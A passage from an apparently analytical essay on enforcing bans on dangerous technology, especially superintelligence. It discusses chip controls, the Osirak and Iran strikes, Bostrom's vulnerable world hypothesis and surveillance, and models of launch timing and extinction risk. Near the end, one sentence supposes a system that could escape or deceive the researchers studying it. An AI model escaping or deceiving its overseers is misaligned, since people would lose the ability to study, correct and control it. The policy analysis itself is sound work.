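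A ban can avoid part of this problem by regulating procedure. *Verifying Restrictions* suggests that organisations doing research close to the forbidden kind should register their plans for review in advance. If inspectors then found forbidden work, either the reviewers had approved it by mistake or somebody had bypassed them, which would be a clear violation whatever the purpose. The reviewers would still have to judge where a line of research might lead, which is difficult even for experts, and read many harmless proposals, although the paper suggests that much of this reading might be automated.

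### Countries that stay outside

A country that doesn't join the ban benefits from everyone else's restraint without giving anything up. It could also attract companies and researchers who want to continue work that is illegal elsewhere. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it takes effect, so negotiations could at first make the problem worse.

Even a few such countries can defeat a complete ban. Suppose three stay outside, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of completing a dangerous project. The chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is 36%. To keep that 30-year risk at 1%, each country's chance would have to be about 0.01% a year.

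Some sites within member states can also be effectively outside the ban, because a government may refuse to let its rivals' inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes. Even if nothing forbidden is happening there, the government can't easily prove it. Barnett thinks leaders might accept intrusive inspections, as they did under START, if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

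The MIRI draft's control of chip production is the strongest answer to states outside the ban, because it would leave them to rely on the chips they already had. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this control to work today, since a chip factory would be too large and complex to build in secret, and to hold up well as the limits on computing power fall.

Those older chips could still be a problem. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but might leave around a million unaccounted for. Better methods would also make old chips more useful. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, then five years from now a thousand hidden chips could do what would take 243,000 of the same chips today.

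Controlling the supply also works only if outsiders cannot make their own chips. Barnett therefore recommends that governments keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. If an outsider develops a chip industry anyway, the ban's members can offer it something worth more than the project, threaten its trade, or use force.

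## Force, surveillance and the price of a complete ban

When a government ignores both offers and sanctions, only force can stop its project. Premise 5 of the argument for outright prevention is that a complete ban is achievable and its drawbacks are acceptable. Those drawbacks include the risk of war, the surveillance a ban might need, and the benefits people would give up.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

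On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. The attack took less than two minutes. Supporters of preventive strikes often cite it as a model. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it set Iraq back as much as 15 years.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osiraq reactor did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kg, and estimates of what the reactor could make in a year ranged from 1 kg (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel). Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium secretly, moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without alerting the French technicians there, who filed daily reports.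 France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped deliveries.

After the strike, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from prison and set him to work on a bomb. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It also switched from plutonium to secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

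Using newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, the outcome Israel wanted to prevent. Reiter dates the programme to an order Hussein gave in 1979, before the strike.

Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the Gulf War in 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that the strike delayed Iraq just long enough, because the inspections and sanctions that followed its defeat kept it from ever getting a bomb. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* makes a similar case for the strike on Iraq and for Israel's destruction of a reactor in Syria, though it concedes that Israel's enemies have since learned to make their sites harder to attack. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had not finished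 designing a bomb by 1991, so Iraq would probably not have had one by then even without the strike.

The defenders may be right that the delay helped, but it helped because Hussein invaded Kuwait and lost, and a ban can't rely on violators to start wars that expose them. Reiter cites an estimate that without the war, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

### Iran since June 2025

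In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again.

Before the first strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. That amount contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten times what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". Iran, which denies wanting a bomb, has not said what happened to the uranium. The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The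 agency's latest inspections covered only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged.

The IAEA also still does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Many see the move as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

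The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Inspectors had been able to measure Iran's stockpile but not to stop it growing, and Iran can't easily turn 60% uranium into the usual bomb material without a working enrichment plant. However, nobody outside Iran can be sure that it doesn't still have one. Bombs also destroy large buildings much more reliably than they destroy a few hundred kilograms of metal or gas that someone may already have moved.

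How much the lost knowledge matters depends on what governments do with the delay. Suppose strikes postpone a rush to build a bomb by five years but cut inspectors' chance of noticing it in time from 90% to 40%. If the rush still comes, the chance that inspectors fail to notice it in time has risen from 10% to 60%. Braut-Hegghammer, writing about a possible strike on Iran, asked "time to do what?" The choices afterwards were more strikes, containment or regime change, and none of them had worked well in Iraq between 1991 and 2003.

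Both countries had let inspectors into the main sites that were later attacked. Other governments may conclude that declaring a site makes it a target, which would be a serious problem for a ban that relies on declarations. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that strikes can give the attackers a false sense of security.

### The vulnerable world argument

Air strikes are of little use against an individual who can do the damage from home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up that possibility in a 2019 paper. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the materials, and somebody would have started destroying cities. Bombs turned out to be hard to make, but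 nobody knew that in advance. His argument runs as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it may reach a point where civilisation is almost certain to be devastated under present institutions. Devastation means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.
2. Among billions of people, a few would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves. Deterrence fails against them even if they are certain to get caught.
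3. States can't watch people closely enough to stop all of these few, and no world authority can make every state try.
4. Secrecy, control of materials and efforts to change people's motives protect against some inventions but not others.
5. General protection therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.
6. These take years to build, and the warning might come only days ahead, so they may have to exist before anyone knows what they are for.

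Bostrom calls the first premise an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The second premise is hard to dispute for very large populations. If one person in a million is undeterrable, the world has about 8,000 such people.

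The fourth premise is stronger than it may look. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from such inventions by only 5% or 10%. Depending on the invention, devastating civilisation might take hundreds of willing users or only one, and halving their number helps only if too few remain.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an official, who could question the wearer or send the police. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He does not say whether it would be worth having, and describes his argument as one consideration among several.

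Watching citizens does little to prevent dangers that arise because states gain by striking first, and it could even make those states more dangerous to each other. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence among these dangers, because competition may push a developer to launch an unsafe system before a rival does. Preventing this would mainly require an agreement between a few powerful states. But if better methods eventually let people train a dangerous model on home computers, stopping them would require something much closer to the Panopticon.

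### When the enforcer is the danger

A system that has to stop every plotter will also catch innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. Even this ratio requires a very accurate test, one that wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, 80 million would be imprisoned.

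Deliberate abuse could be worse. A government with complete surveillance could find its opponents before they organised, and a world government could leave them nowhere to flee. Bostrom calls the danger of building such a system and leaving it on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". An enforcer therefore adds a risk of its own, which grows the longer the ban has to last. If a world authority had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a lasting tyranny, the chance within a century would be about 10%.

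Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it, and officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Both points are reasonable, but requiring several parties to agree is a safeguard only if they stay independent, which is difficult when one of them controls the police.

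Surveillance could also make more people want to destroy the world. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. If surveillance stopped 90% of attempts but oppression made ten times as many people try, the risk would be no lower. A novel is weak evidence of how often oppression has this effect, and nobody has measured it.

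Ćirković would instead map how technologies depend on each other, so that researchers could identify dangerous ones before reaching them. Such a map would help most with a narrow ban on a project that needs a rare material or an enormous factory. Bostrom also recommends starting with narrow measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. These measures cost much less than general surveillance, but protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen.

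### Careful developers stop first

Bans work best on people who are willing to obey them. Sandberg observes that researchers and companies usually work openly and try to follow the law, whereas criminals are already breaking it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports the same objection to restraining AI, that campaigns would mostly discourage the most careful companies and reckless ones would develop the technology first.

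Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of building superintelligence, and the first success settles the outcome. Nine are careful, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it succeeds. The tenth is careless and has a 50% chance. Without a ban, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years is 13%. If a ban stops only the nine careful developers, the chance is still 13%, because a success is much less likely but also much more dangerous. Over 60 years, the ban raises the chance from 14% to 23%.

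This objection depends on careful developers being much safer than careless ones. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, closing nine of the ten projects greatly lowers the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years. The objection is also weaker against controls on chips or materials, which can stop careless developers as well as careful ones.

Grace adds that the pressure to build is often weaker than people assume. Societies have held back many valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. This is a good answer to the claim that all technology is inevitable, but a careless developer may not understand the danger.

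### Exemptions for the enforcers

The states strong enough to enforce a ban are also the ones best able to exempt themselves. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause on AI with an exception for national security could move the work from companies to armed forces. The work would then have less public oversight and focus more on destructive uses, and a small group might find it easier to seize power.

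Exemptions also give other countries a grievance. After the Osirak strike, Hussein asked his chief physicist why Israel could develop nuclear weapons when Iraq couldn't, according to Reiter. He may have wanted a bomb regardless, but a government that means to cheat can use unequal rules to justify cheating at home and abroad.

An international ban with no military exemption would avoid much of this. But Bostrom points out that it would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, so a mistaken ban could last forever. A more complete ban may be harder to recognize as unnecessary.

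### What a permanent ban gives up

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could probably cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a chance x that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately increases life expectancy if

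(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. The result relies heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

That calculation compares building now with never building. Bostrom finds that when waiting makes the technology safer, waiting a while is often better. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year. In his basic model, developers should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, which roughly matches the loss from people dying during that year. The best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

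Bostrom suspects that safety research will go fastest once developers have the system to study. He therefore leans towards moving quickly until they have it, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, though he does not recommend a policy. A late pause would be dangerous if the system could escape or deceive the people studying it.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, and that most people would reject such a gamble if asked. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few percent, far below 97%, could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted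 to survive should accept more.

A conditional ban partly answers the objection about lost lives, because it ends when researchers show that the technology is safe. One option Grace thinks worth considering is to stop certain kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, and to stop them forever if they can't be made safe. The MIRI draft has conditions for ending its halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

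Bostrom worries that a temporary ban would become permanent by default. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another decade, and as they grow old, younger people with the same preference may replace them. A ban could be designed to expire unless governments renewed it, but then a single deadlocked negotiation could end it before the technology was safe. Its designers therefore have to weigh the risk of the ban lasting too long against the risk of it ending too early.

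Waiting has other drawbacks even if the ban ends. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, and developers could then advance very suddenly when it was lifted. The delay also hurts people who are old or seriously ill the most, because they have less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old.

### How bad and how likely the harm must be

Bostrom's basic model makes it possible to compare launching superintelligence now with a 20-year ban. Suppose safety improves by 10% a year during the ban, nobody evades it, and developers launch when it ends. The average living person can then expect this many more years of life:

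| Extinction risk if launched now | Risk after 20 years | Years of life if launched now | Years of life with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1,372 | 863 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 1,120 | 844 |
| 50% | 6.1% | 700 | 813 |
| 90% | 10.9% | 140 | 772 |

For people alive today, the ban is worth having if the initial risk is above about 41%. A permanent ban leaves them with 40 years, which is worse than either choice in every row.

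Counting future generations can make the ban worthwhile. At an initial risk of 20%, the ban reduces each living person's life expectancy by about 276 years but raises humanity's chance of survival by nearly 18 percentage points. It is worthwhile if survival would lead to at least 20 future lives of 80 years for every person alive now, or about 1,200 years of births at today's rate. At an initial risk of 2%, the threshold is about 360 future lives per person, or more than 20,000 years of births. Someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years, and counts future lives equally with present ones, should accept the ban in both cases.

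The ban's own dangers make it harder to justify. If it had a 5% chance of ending in a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the figure at a 20% initial risk would rise from 20 future lives to 31. If the chance of tyranny were above 18%, the ban would make a good future less likely than launching immediately would. Slow safety research has an even larger effect in this example, since progress of 2% a year instead of 10% would raise the figure to about 70 future lives with no risk of tyranny.

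Few other technologies offer benefits on this scale, so banning them can be worthwhile even when the odds of disaster are much lower. Suppose a ban on mirror bacteria that left mirror drugs legal cost $1 billion a year in enforcement and lost research, and eliminated the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. At $1 million per life, the ban would pay for itself if that chance were above one in a million per year.
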